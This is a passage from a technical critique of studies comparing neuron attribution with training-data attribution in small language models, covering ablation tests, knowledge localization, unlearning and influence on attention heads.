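On MNLI, the top examples from NA-Instances were more varied than those from influence functions, in both hidden states and vocabulary. On AVeriTeC, they were the least varied of all the groups, even though NA-Instances found nearly twice as many different claims as influence functions. This low variety makes sense because NA-Instances looks for claims that depend on the same neurons, but it weakens the general statement in Yu and colleagues' abstract that neuron attribution reveals more diverse information.

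The losses help explain why the rankings differ. On AVeriTeC, the examples at the bottom of the influence-function ranking had an average loss of 1.1, compared with 0.2 for random examples, because a gradient score far from zero, whether positive or negative, requires a large error. Examples at the bottom of the NA-Instances ranking only lack shared neurons, so their average loss was no higher than that of random examples on AVeriTeC and about half that of random examples on MNLI.

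The top of the MNLI ranking is more surprising because NA-Instances has no loss term, yet its top examples had a higher average loss (0.52) than those of influence functions (0.38). One reason could be that DCNS doesn't normalise attribution scores. When the model's prediction is uncertain, silencing a neuron can change the probability a lot, so uncertain examples may get larger attribution scores and rank higher.

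Yu and colleagues suspected that a more varied selection of examples is more useful for fine-tuning. They fitted a linear model that predicts a fine-tuned model's accuracy from the four measures. The coefficient for cosine similarity was −1 on AVeriTeC and −0.3741 on MNLI so, as they had expected, selections of similar examples went with lower accuracy.

The other coefficients cast some doubt on this regression. More distinct tokens were also associated with lower accuracy on both datasets, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. On AVeriTeC, the bottom examples from NA-Instances have 1,202 more distinct tokens than its top examples and are about 51 tokens longer on average. The coefficients imply that the larger vocabulary lowers accuracy by about 2.2 and the greater length raises it by about 1.8. Accuracy can only range from 0 to 1, so neither effect can be real. Longer texts contain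 more distinct tokens, and the regression evidently can't separate the effect of length from that of vocabulary.

### Shared neurons

In the other direction, Yu and colleagues compared the top neurons from neuron attribution with IF-Neurons and with GS-Neurons. In each comparison, they counted how many neurons were on both lists and how many were on only one. Neuron attribution's list included most of the IF-Neurons and many other neurons. The results for GS-Neurons were similar.

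This result may overstate the agreement, because most of one list can lie inside another even when the lists share only a small part of their combined contents. Suppose neuron attribution returns 100 different neurons. IF-Neurons starts from 100 training examples, but many of them have the same top neuron, so it returns only eight different neurons, seven of which are among the 100. Then 88 percent of the IF-Neurons are on the other list, but the shared neurons make up only 7 percent of the 101 neurons on the two lists combined.

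Such a short list is likely because the same training examples recur and each contributes one neuron. With BLOOM on MNLI, the top ten examples always come from the same 30, so IF-Neurons can include at most 30 different neurons across the test set. Neuron attribution has no such limit, because it runs on each test input separately and can select different neurons each time. Since the conversion from examples to neurons restricts IF-Neurons to a small number, neuron attribution's longer list doesn't show that it found more of the knowledge stored in the model.

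If the lists of examples depend mainly on the label, IF-Neurons would also return nearly the same neurons for every claim labeled "refuted". The overlap would be real, but it would not explain why the model labeled the golden-tickets claim "refuted".

Chance alone would produce almost no overlap. OPT-125m has 36,864 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share about 0.27 neurons on average. But this baseline is too easy to beat. A harder one is the overlap for neurons derived from random training examples, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

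Their conclusion that the two kinds of attribution give different explanations therefore rests mainly on the training examples. They found that most of the neurons in one list were also in the other.

### Finding a known shortcut

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the methods could reveal a shortcut the models had learned, because overlap doesn't show which method is more useful. They used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to mislead models that rely on shared words. For example, "The banker is in a tall building" doesn't entail "The banker is tall", although every word of the second sentence is in the first. The fine-tuned models got 50 or 51 percent of the pairs right, about the same as guessing.

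As Pezeshkpour and colleagues had done, they took pairs that a model wrongly labeled as entailment and measured the word overlap in the most influential MNLI training pairs. The average for the single most influential pair was:

| Model | Random pair | NA-Instances | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.213 |
| BLOOM-560m | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.130 |

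NA-Instances was barely better than random for OPT and BLOOM, and gradient similarity beat it for Pythia. Over the top ten pairs, however, NA-Instances averaged 0.231 with Pythia, clearly above gradient similarity (0.171) and random pairs (0.161). With OPT and BLOOM it averaged 0.161, marginally below random. Influence functions averaged even less, at 0.137 for OPT and 0.131 for BLOOM.

Yu and colleagues conclude that NA-Instances generally finds more training pairs with high overlap. That is generous, since only one model shows sizeable gains over random pairs. They also don't report how much these averages vary. If BLOOM's list depends only on the predicted label here too, its top pair would be the same for every mistake in the test, and the 0.130 would describe only that pair.

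Yu and colleagues also compared against weak methods, leaving out normalised gradients and retrieval by hidden states, which had done best in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' test. The numbers from the two tests aren't comparable. Random MNLI pairs averaged 0.40 in the earlier test, which suggests that the two studies define overlap differently.

Even a high overlap wouldn't prove that the model used the shortcut. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov warn that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient. They fitted a quadratic curve relating the word overlap of training pairs to their influence. Its coefficient is large when word overlap is higher at both ends of the influence ranking than in the middle. The coefficient was 0.00374 for a HANS pair that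 the model labeled as entailment. It was nearly as large, at 0.00359, for a pair that the model labeled as non-entailment, where the shortcut hadn't decided the answer. For an ordinary MNLI pair, it was 0.00074.

These are single examples, but they suggest that the overlap may depend more on what the test pair looks like than on whether the model got it wrong. Yu and colleagues tested only pairs that the models got wrong. Running the same test on pairs the models got right would help show which matters more.

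### Did combining the methods work better?

In the 2026 write-up of her keynote, Augenstein describes the artifact test more favourably, writing that the combined methods discovered artifacts more effectively than either instance attribution or neuron attribution alone.

The 2024 experiment doesn't compare a combination of instance and neuron attribution with each one alone. It includes NA-Instances, influence functions, gradient similarity and random pairs, none of which merges the results of the two kinds of attribution. NA-Instances could be called a combination because it uses neurons to choose training examples, but there is no result for neuron attribution alone to compare it with, since a list of neurons has no word overlap to measure. Gradient similarity, which is instance attribution alone, beat NA-Instances for Pythia's top example.

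There is better evidence for combining instance attribution with feature attribution. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) retrieved influential training examples, then used feature attribution to highlight the words that made them influential. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and tested it on 1,000 HANS pairs. A variant of influence functions alone detected the word-overlap artifact at a rate of 32.0 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for the random baseline. Adding feature attribution raised the rate to 37.9–39.5 percent. When they instead retrieved examples by similarity of hidden states, the combined rates were 71.6–80.9 percent.

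The choice of retrieval method thus mattered far more than adding highlighting to influence functions did. When NA-Instances does find the artifact, it may therefore be because it measures similarity, although none of these combinations used neurons.

### Larger and generative models

Yu and colleagues tested only English-language tasks and models with at most 560 million weights, fine-tuned to choose a label or an answer. They acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to test very large models. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of their comparison on larger models or on models that generate text.

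In a research plan, Li and Sen (2025) proposed combining influence functions with an analysis of a model's internal structures. Their preliminary results concern efficient ways to find influential training data in GPT-2 small. *Concept Influence* connects training data to a model's internals more directly, by estimating how examples affect interpretable directions, but it doesn't compare a ranking of examples with a ranking of neurons.

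The numbers could easily be different for a model that generates text. Its last layer scores tens of thousands of tokens, so even if the lists of influential examples still depended mainly on the output, there would be far more than three or four lists.

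## Tests of whether the selected neurons and examples matter

When two rankings disagree, comparing them more closely can't show which one is right. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from language models, rejects such comparisons as circular. If one attribution method defines the correct answer, scoring a second method against it measures only how much the two agree.

Testing whether a ranking of neurons or training examples is right requires changing the model or its training data and measuring the effect. It also requires a random baseline, because an effect that any neurons or examples would produce is not evidence for the selected ones. Yu and colleagues ran two such tests on neurons and one on training examples.

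### Keeping one neuron

In the sufficiency test, Yu and colleagues set every MLP neuron to zero except the highest-ranked one and counted how often the model still predicted the same label. The table gives the percentage of predictions that did not change.

| Model | Neuron kept | AVeriTeC | MNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Random | 87.00 | 88.77 | 81.93 |
| OPT-125m | Neuron attribution | 88.00 | 88.80 | 81.90 |
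| Pythia-410m | Random | 77.80 | 86.23 | 65.30 |
| Pythia-410m | Neuron attribution | 77.60 | 86.21 | 65.27 |
| BLOOM-560m | Random | 69.80 | 82.31 | 75.92 |
| BLOOM-560m | Neuron attribution | 70.60 | 82.42 | 76.00 |

The largest advantage for neuron attribution is one percentage point. Most of the AVeriTeC percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 claims, so one point would be five claims. IF-Neurons and GS-Neurons also stayed within about 1.5 points of the random neuron.

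Keeping only the top neuron and keeping only a random one produce nearly identical models, because thousands of neurons are silenced in both. The test therefore measures how many predictions stay the same without the silenced neurons, and that number would be almost the same for any ranking.

Yu and colleagues also don't make clear how much of the model they suppressed. They write that they suppressed "all neurons within the MLP layer except one", which could mean the MLP in one layer or in every layer. If it was only one layer of OPT-125m, the other eleven worked normally, and it isn't surprising that most predictions stayed the same.

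If neurons were silenced in all twelve layers, the result is remarkable. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided silencing neurons in the lowest layer because doing so damaged the model's memory of all sorts of text. But a classifier might be less affected, since choosing one of three labels is easier than reciting a memorized text.

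Yu and colleagues attribute the surviving predictions to attention. That fits Yu and Ananiadou's finding that attention contributes a lot to factual answers, but the test doesn't isolate attention, because the word embeddings and the classification layer also remained active. Most of the MLPs did too if the researchers silenced only one layer.

A cruder explanation, quite possible on AVeriTeC, is that the damaged model gives every input the same label. If 56.8 percent of the test claims are false, as in the training set, and OPT gets 72 percent of all claims right, then it could have predicted "refuted" for as many as 85 percent of them (the 56.8 percent plus the 28 percent it gets wrong). A damaged model that always answered "refuted" would preserve all of those predictions. The 69.8 percent for BLOOM and 77.8 percent for Pythia could therefore come from models whose answers no longer depend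 on the claim.

A constant answer can't explain the results on MNLI. Its three labels are about equally common, so by the same calculation a constant answer could preserve at most 63 percent of OPT's predictions and 70 percent of Pythia's, but 86 to 89 percent stayed the same. The damaged models must still have been responding to the sentences, although this doesn't show which of the remaining parts produced the predictions. Yu and colleagues could have distinguished constant answers from responses to the sentences by reporting how often the models predicted each label after the silencing.

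### Silencing a hundred neurons

The comprehensiveness test silences the 100 highest-ranked neurons and leaves the rest active. A lower percentage of unchanged predictions is better, because it means the selected neurons mattered.

| Dataset | Model | Random | Neuron attribution | IF-Neurons | GS-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | OPT-125m | 99.93 | 67.80 | 98.60 | 96.20 |
| AVeriTeC | Pythia-410m | 99.93 | 99.84 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
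| AVeriTeC | BLOOM-560m | 99.80 | 68.80 | 95.20 | 88.80 |
| MNLI | OPT-125m | 99.77 | 94.99 | 99.76 | 99.67 |
| MNLI | Pythia-410m | 99.90 | 99.82 | 99.91 | 99.95 |
| MNLI | BLOOM-560m | 99.89 | 94.69 | 99.95 | 98.85 |

On AVeriTeC, silencing the neurons selected by neuron attribution changed almost a third of OPT's and BLOOM's predictions, while silencing random neurons changed almost none. This is the clearest evidence in the study that one of the rankings can be used to identify neurons or examples that affect predictions.

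Yu and colleagues' summary doesn't match these numbers well. They describe neuron attribution as slightly better than the other methods on AVeriTeC and MNLI, but its lead over random neurons on AVeriTeC is more than 30 points for two models and almost zero for the third. They also write that IF-Neurons and GS-Neurons differ from random neurons by less than 1.0 on both tests, but for BLOOM on AVeriTeC the differences are 4.6 and 11.0 points.

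The gap between those two lists is odd, because influence functions and gradient similarity select mostly the same training examples. A few neurons that appear in only one list may explain the gap.

The paper doesn't discuss why silencing the 100 chosen neurons had so little effect on Pythia. The total number of neurons can't be the reason, because Pythia-410m and BLOOM-560m each have 98,304 MLP neurons, and the same test had a large effect on BLOOM.

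On CommonsenseQA, all three methods did slightly worse than random selection with every model. In OPT, for example, silencing the selected neurons left every prediction unchanged, compared with 99.34 percent for random neurons. The task may explain this, because a neuron that raises the scores of all five answers equally can look important for each answer without affecting which one the model chooses.

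The comparison between neuron attribution and the converted lists is uneven because neuron attribution chooses neurons for the test input, while IF-Neurons and GS-Neurons come from other inputs. The converted lists may also contain far fewer than 100 distinct neurons, so a fairer test would silence the same number of distinct neurons for each method.

### When silencing more neurons changes less

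Silencing 100 chosen neurons changed 32 percent of OPT's predictions on AVeriTeC, but silencing all neurons except the top one changed only 12 percent, which is strange because the second test removed more of the model.

This could be partly because the first test covered all the layers and the second covered only one. But the same thing can happen when both tests cover the same neurons. Suppose that, for the golden-tickets claim, 100 neurons add 5 points to the score for "refuted", the other neurons subtract 4, and attention adds 1. The model predicts "refuted" if the total is above zero.

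| What remains active | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 | Refuted |
| All except the 100 neurons | −4 + 1 = −3 | Another verdict |
| Attention only | 1 | Refuted |

Integrated gradients gives the highest scores to neurons that support the prediction. Silencing only those neurons flips the prediction because the neurons that oppose it stay active, whereas silencing all neurons removes both groups.

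The sufficiency test doesn't support Yu and colleagues' inference that much of the model's knowledge isn't in the MLP neurons. In the example, the MLPs contribute strongly both for and against the verdict, yet the verdict is the same without them. The comprehensiveness result also needs careful interpretation, because the 100 neurons' effect on the prediction depended partly on the activity of the other neurons.

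### Replacing activations with realistic values

Setting an activation to zero can also put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Suppose a neuron has an activation near 3 on every claim and 3.2 on the golden-tickets claim. Later layers were trained with values near 3, so setting the activation to zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to this claim.

Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs. In the example, it changes 3.2 to 3, which removes only the part specific to the claim. Another method, often called resampling, replaces the activation with one from a different input. For example, one could remove the mention of April Fool's Day from the evidence, record the neuron's activation on the edited text, and insert that value into the original run. If the verdict changes, the neuron matters to how the model uses that piece of evidence.

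Whether to use zero or mean ablation depends on what the test is meant to show. Zero ablation would detect a neuron that pushes every claim towards "refuted", while mean ablation would mostly miss it because its activation is the same for every claim. Missing such a neuron may be an advantage when the goal is to explain why the model gave a particular verdict on a particular claim. Realistic activation values matter most in tests like sufficiency, where setting thousands of neurons to zero at once makes the model's internal state especially unusual.

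### Neurons with a known location

A more direct test is to train a piece of knowledge into known neurons and see whether a method finds them. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this with 156 sentences defining people, products and other things that became known in 2021, after their language models' training data ended. For each sentence, they chose a small random share of the MLP neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors (the *vᵢ* of the earlier formula) until the model had memorized the sentence. They measured recall, the percentage of the altered neurons that a method placed near the top of its ranking.

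The table shows recall when they altered 0.1 percent of the neurons and each method also selected 0.1 percent.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | Pythia (2.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Zero-out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 |
| Activation size | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 |
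| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Zero-out sets each neuron's activation to zero, one neuron at a time, and measures the change in loss. Slimming and Hard Concrete, which come from research on making networks smaller, learn a mask over all the neurons together. The mask is trained to keep the loss on the sentence low while using as few neurons as possible.

Integrated gradients was far better than chance at finding the altered neurons in every model. In the smallest model, about the size of OPT-125m, it found more than half of them. In the two larger models in the table, it found less than 20 percent. In Pythia, it did slightly worse than ranking neurons by activation size, a baseline it had easily beaten in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

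Integrated gradients has similar recall to Zero-out throughout, as expected, since it estimates the effect of silencing a neuron. The failure of both methods in larger models may therefore come from testing neurons one at a time, which misses neurons that can replace one another, rather than from errors in the gradients. Methods that consider all the neurons together can avoid this problem.

However, low recall doesn't always mean that the attribution method is wrong. The test identifies the output vectors that changed while the model memorized a sentence, but some of them may contribute little to reciting it. The model may also depend on neurons that didn't change. *LACUNA* criticises an earlier injection method for training only the chosen weights on the new information, without balancing this with general language modeling. *LACUNA* fixes where the knowledge will be stored before the model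 sees the data, and it chooses individual weights instead of whole neurons.

Chang, Thomason and Jia also tested texts that the models had memorized in ordinary training, including 505 for each of two Pythia models. No one knows where these texts are stored, so they silenced the selected neurons and measured how much of the text the model could still complete. When they silenced the 0.5 percent of neurons that Hard Concrete selected in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the model forgot 57.7 percent of the target text's tokens on average.

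The experiments also tested whether erasing one text damaged the model's memory of others. All the methods had trouble avoiding this, so even a method that erased the target text had found neurons that were not specific to it.

Yu and colleagues' comprehensiveness test has no such control. Silencing the neurons for the golden-tickets claim might also change the verdict on most other claims the model calls "refuted". Repeating the test on those claims would show how specific the neurons are.

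### Does finding knowledge help to change it?

Many researchers locate knowledge in order to edit or remove it, so one possible test of a location is whether an edit there works. For causal tracing, Hase and colleagues (2023) changed facts in several ways, including fine-tuning one layer or five adjacent layers, and compared each edit's success with the importance that causal tracing gave to the edited location. They concluded, as Chang, Thomason and Jia report, that the two are uncorrelated.

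Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without harming the rest. They tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights and an OLMo model with 7 billion. The models had to forget a tenth of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors and retain the others.

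Lee and colleagues first compared random selection with three existing localization methods, which choose where in the model to make changes. They applied the same unlearning method to 10 percent of the MLP output vectors in each case. Their main score combines forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, and higher is better. Randomly chosen vectors scored 0.529 in Llama, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three localization methods, and 0.582 in OLMo, compared with 0.508 to 0.542.

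Perhaps these methods had just looked in the wrong places. To find out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right place:

1. They fine-tuned a model on only the questions it was supposed to retain.
2. They trained it on the questions it would later have to forget, changing only a random 10 percent of the output vectors.
3. They made it forget those questions by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

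Knowing the true location made no clear difference to unlearning. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores for the true location and the alternative differed by at most 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant. With a second measure included, the true location scored better in nine of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce.

These unlearning methods target the model's final output, so they may not make full use of a known location. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each MLP's output to match its output in the model from the first step, which had never seen the questions. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

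With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage. Training could also have compensated for a poor choice of neurons, because it could change a tenth of all the output vectors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is artificial and that the result may not hold for models that learned the material with all their weights.

The result is also weaker evidence about neuron attribution than it may seem, because training can change an answer without changing the neurons that originally produced it. It can do this by adding a new contribution that cancels the old one, whereas silencing neurons only removes contributions. Chang, Thomason and Jia give this reason for testing a location by silencing neurons. A ranking can therefore correctly identify the neurons a prediction depends on without helping to decide which weights to train.

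Other evidence fits this distinction. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identified vectors in the weights of two language models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly kept the models from using them. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to recover it.

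Where an edit is made may matter more when someone later tries to recover the knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes that edits should be more robust in the MLPs that look up a fact than in the later parts that extract the answer, because editing the later parts could leave the fact available to another extraction method.

### Training on the selected examples

To test the training examples, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned new models on only the first few percent of each method's ranking. They fine-tuned others on examples from the bottom of the rankings and on random selections of the same size. They define the test by how many of the original predictions the new model preserves, but the results they describe are accuracies.

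On AVeriTeC, random examples gave better models than examples chosen by any of the rankings. On MNLI, examples from the bottom of the NA-Instances ranking generally did best. With OPT-125m, those examples and the random ones both reached about 0.55 accuracy, while all the other selections stayed below 0.40, not much better than guessing among three labels. CommonsenseQA was the only dataset where examples from the top of the rankings beat those from the bottom in all three models.

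The largest difference in accuracy between the top and bottom of a ranking was 0.6, for NA-Instances on AVeriTeC. The models fine-tuned on all the claims reached only 0.70 to 0.72, so one of the two selections must have given an accuracy of about 0.12 or less, unless the other beat full training. That is worse than guessing at random among the four verdicts. A selection made up mostly of one of the rarer verdicts could cause this, because the new model would learn to give that verdict for every claim.

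Yu and colleagues conclude that the examples chosen by influence functions and gradient similarity don't help to explain the final model's performance. That is a fair reading for overall performance, but instance attribution tries to explain individual predictions, and examples that explain one prediction well can make a poor training set. Suppose the model called the golden-tickets claim false because of ten satirical stories. A model trained on those ten alone might answer "refuted" to everything. It would give the same answer on the golden-tickets claim but do badly on the rest of the test set.

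A random selection, by contrast, contains every label and a range of subjects in roughly the right proportions, so it can produce a reasonable model without containing any example that mattered to the golden tickets. The test therefore favors varied, balanced selections. Yu and colleagues blame the poor results on a lack of diversity.

The test also measures something different from what influence functions estimate. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change in one example's weight, whereas training on only the top few percent of examples removes nearly all the others. An example that corrects a rare error in a well-trained model may be useless, or even misleading, to a model that hasn't yet learned the basics. Unnormalised gradient scores favour such examples because they rank high-loss examples highly.

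### Removing examples and retraining

The removal tests that Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran come closer to the question, because they retrain the model on everything except the highest-ranked examples. But they examine only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score examines all of it. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, describe the procedure:

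1. Remove a random part of the training set and retrain the model.
2. Measure how much the model's loss on the test input has changed.
3. Predict the same change by adding up the attribution scores of the removed examples.
4. Repeat this for many random subsets, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order, and a score near 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a method predicts that removing three different subsets would raise the loss by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the measured rises are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.02. The method has the largest effect right but the other two in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.5. The score depends only on the order, so if the last measured rise had been 0.005, the correlation would be 1 even though the predictions are about ten times too large.

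Removing many examples at once makes the effect easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues eliminate this variation by fixing every source of randomness, so the same training data always produce the same weights. Their score therefore applies to one particular training run, as neuron attribution does.

The linear datamodeling score also assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, so it can miss effects that appear only when a whole group is removed. About 110 of AVeriTeC's training claims are satirical. Removing a random half of the training set would leave around 55 of them, probably enough to learn from, so the test would almost never show what happens when all the satire is missing. Removing the highest-ranked examples can show this if the method ranks the satirical claims together, so it makes sense to use both tests.

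Chen and colleagues write that approximate influence functions and similar fast methods have often been poor at predicting the results of retraining neural networks. MAGIC, an exact alternative, works backwards through every step of training to calculate how a test loss depends on each training example's weight. It predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly, but it needs a separate backward pass through the entire training run for each test loss.

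Chen and colleagues reduce this computation when there are many predictions to explain. One backward pass can measure a weighted mixture of several predictions, and their method estimates the individual influences from a limited number of such mixtures. It did better than the other computationally feasible methods they tried on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million weights.

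*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) traces predictions to training examples without using gradients with respect to the model's weights. For each of many overlapping subsets of the training data, it learns a small correction that uses the model's internal activations to adjust its output. The correction has to improve predictions on the subset while leaving predictions on other examples nearly unchanged. For a new test input, *STRIDE* applies each correction and records how much the loss changes. It then looks for a small set of training examples that could account for all these changes. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million examples.

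Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on the pretraining of language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. They report that it had the highest linear datamodeling score of the methods they compared, which included gradient methods and methods based on the similarity of representations, and that it was more than 12 times faster than the strongest of the others.

Two details of STRIDE's design call for some caution. Part of its training objective pushes the effects of the corrections to add up across examples, which is also an assumption behind the linear datamodeling score. Dagli and colleagues also describe the corrections as fitted to the results of actual retraining, but the training procedure only simulates retraining by improving predictions on the subset. The high score is still evidence that the simulation works, as long as the changes measured in the test come from models that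 were actually retrained.

Researchers could also use the linear datamodeling score to compare NA-Instances directly with influence functions, since both assign a number to every training example. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single graphics card, so most research groups could retrain OPT-125m on a hundred random subsets of AVeriTeC's 2,768 claims.

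## Measuring training influence on a model's internal units

The influence function can be derived for any quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, not only for a loss. A neuron's activation, an attention head's behaviour, or the strength of a concept in the model's internal state can therefore replace the test loss. Training examples can then be ranked by their effect on that unit, which connects examples to units without IA-Neurons or NA-Instances.

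Replacing the loss changes the explanation target, which is the quantity that the scores explain. The estimator, the method of calculating the scores, can stay the same. When two rankings differ, it helps to know whether the target or the estimator is responsible.

### Influence on one attention head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Jianhui Chen, not the Chen of *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*), score a training example *z* by its influence on a single unit:

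−∇ₛ*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*ₛ⁻¹ ∇ₛ*f*

The probe function *f* measures how well the unit works on a set of test texts. The subscript *s* restricts the gradients and the Hessian to the unit's weights. EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian. A positive score means that giving *z* more weight in training should raise *f*.

The experiments concern two types of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. For example, if a text contains "golden tickets" and "golden" appears again later, an induction head attends to the "tickets" after the first "golden" and makes "tickets" a more likely prediction for the next word.

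For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention that the head pays to the preceding token, and the weights are the query and key matrices, which determine where the head attends. For an induction head, the probe is how much the head's output adds to the score of the token it should copy, and the weights also include the value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on. Both probes use random tokens so that they measure the pattern rather than knowledge of particular words.

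### Removing and duplicating influential examples

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights from scratch and focused on the period when the heads form. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 text samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. In one experiment, they ignored the gradients of the selected samples, which amounts to deleting the samples. In another, they inserted extra copies of the samples shortly before this period.

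Deleting the selected samples made the head form later or more weakly, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or adding random samples had little effect. These results held for both types of head and all four model sizes.

The samples selected for induction heads were mostly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple search for repetition might have worked as well by comparing these samples with a control group matched for repeated word pairs and triples, among other properties. The selected samples had a larger effect than the control group.

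They also asked another language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 highest-ranked samples and write programs that generate similar text. With this synthetic text added, the induction head's score at the end of the period was 10 to 16 percent higher than with ordinary training. The synthetic text kept the samples' structure and little else, so the structure was at least partly responsible for their influence.

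However, the selected samples affected how quickly the head formed much more than whether it formed, since the models trained with deletions and with duplicates eventually reached similar head scores. The induction score still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored 95 percent of the samples during the critical period, and influential samples from other stages of training worked about as well as those from that period. They conclude that the head results from the training data as a whole.

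Instance attribution and neuron attribution can look inconsistent when neither is wrong. Chen and colleagues confirmed that silencing the induction head in the smallest model lowers the score of the correct token in a copying task. A method that ranks units would therefore rank the head highly for such a prediction. But a method that ranks training examples by the effect of removing them might give every example a low score, because the head would have formed anyway.

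### The same examples for different heads

Each ranking explains one head, but the rankings for different heads can be very similar. In the 14-million-weight model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their most influential samples with each other, but far fewer with three heads that do other things. Samples selected for one induction head also had roughly ten times as much estimated influence on the other induction heads as on most of the remaining heads. When Chen and colleagues deleted or duplicated the samples for one induction head, the other induction heads' scores changed too.

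The low overlap with unrelated heads is evidence that the method doesn't just find high-loss samples, which would rank highly for every head. But the overlap among induction heads means that a list of training examples may identify a function without showing which unit performs it. Suppose training on the same ten satirical claims produced two neurons that respond to jokes. The golden-tickets verdict might depend mostly on one neuron and the magazine-cover verdict mostly on the other. IA-Neurons would then return the wrong neuron for the golden tickets, even though it had the right influential examples.

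The heads were less predictable in the 160-million-weight model, where some became weaker after an intervention and others became stronger. One head's induction score fell by 0.26, whereas no head's score in the smallest model changed by more than about 0.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models can redistribute a function among several heads, but didn't investigate this further.

The interventions also affected in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Chen and colleagues measured this ability by comparing the loss late in a passage with the loss at its beginning. In-context learning improved when they strengthened the induction heads and got worse when they weakened them. They call this causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but concede that there could be confounders. Repetitive text might also teach a model to use earlier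 text in other ways, which would improve in-context learning even if induction heads contributed nothing.

### What the method would measure for a neuron

Chen and colleagues say their method can be applied to neurons, sparse autoencoder features and attention heads, but they report no experiment on MLP neurons. For sparse autoencoder features, they show the highest-ranked samples for two features in a Pythia model, one related to LaTeX and the other to line breaks, but report no retraining. They also applied the method to attention heads in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, again without retraining. Tracing took 384 GPU hours for the larger OLMo model, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model.

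For an MLP neuron, they suggest using its activation on texts that should trigger it as the probe, and its input and output vectors, *kᵢ* and *vᵢ*, as the weights. The output vector would contribute nothing to this score, because the neuron's activation, gelu(*h* · *kᵢ*), doesn't depend on it. Without the curvature term, and for one position in each text, the score becomes

−(*g* · *vᵢ*) × (*h*test · *h*train)

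multiplied by the slope of gelu on each input. Here *g* is the gradient of the training example's loss at the output of the MLP. The first factor, with its minus sign, is positive if a higher activation would have lowered the training example's loss. Training on the magazine-cover hoax would thus raise the neuron's activation on the golden-tickets claim if the neuron helps with the hoax and the two claims enter the MLP in similar states.

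This score would miss training examples that changed what the neuron does when it is active. An example could leave the activation the same but turn *vᵢ* away from "refuted" and towards "supported". A better probe for comparison with neuron attribution would be the neuron's contribution to the score for "refuted", which depends on both vectors. Chen and colleagues' experiments on induction heads suggest that the choice of probe matters. When their probe measured only where the head attends, and not what it copies, the samples they selected had a smaller effect on training.

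The score would also miss indirect effects. A training example can change earlier layers, which alters *h* and therefore the neuron's activation, even if *kᵢ* stays the same. Chen and colleagues deliberately exclude these effects. An induction head, for example, relies on previous-token heads, so adding up influence along the whole path would make it hard to tell which of these heads an example had affected.

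### From influence to activation in four steps

*Concept Influence* keeps all the weights that could affect the target and replaces the test loss with the strength of a concept. A concept direction is a vector *v* in the model's activation space at one layer, found for example by training a linear probe. If *a*(test) is the model's internal state at that layer, the strength of the concept is *v* · *a*(test). The influence of a training example on it is

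−∇(*v* · *a*(test))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The paper leaves out the minus sign, but keeping it means that a positive score stands for an example that strengthens the concept. Four simplifications then turn this into a plain activation score:

1. **Drop the curvature.** Replacing *H* with the identity matrix gives the dot product of two gradients, as in gradient similarity.
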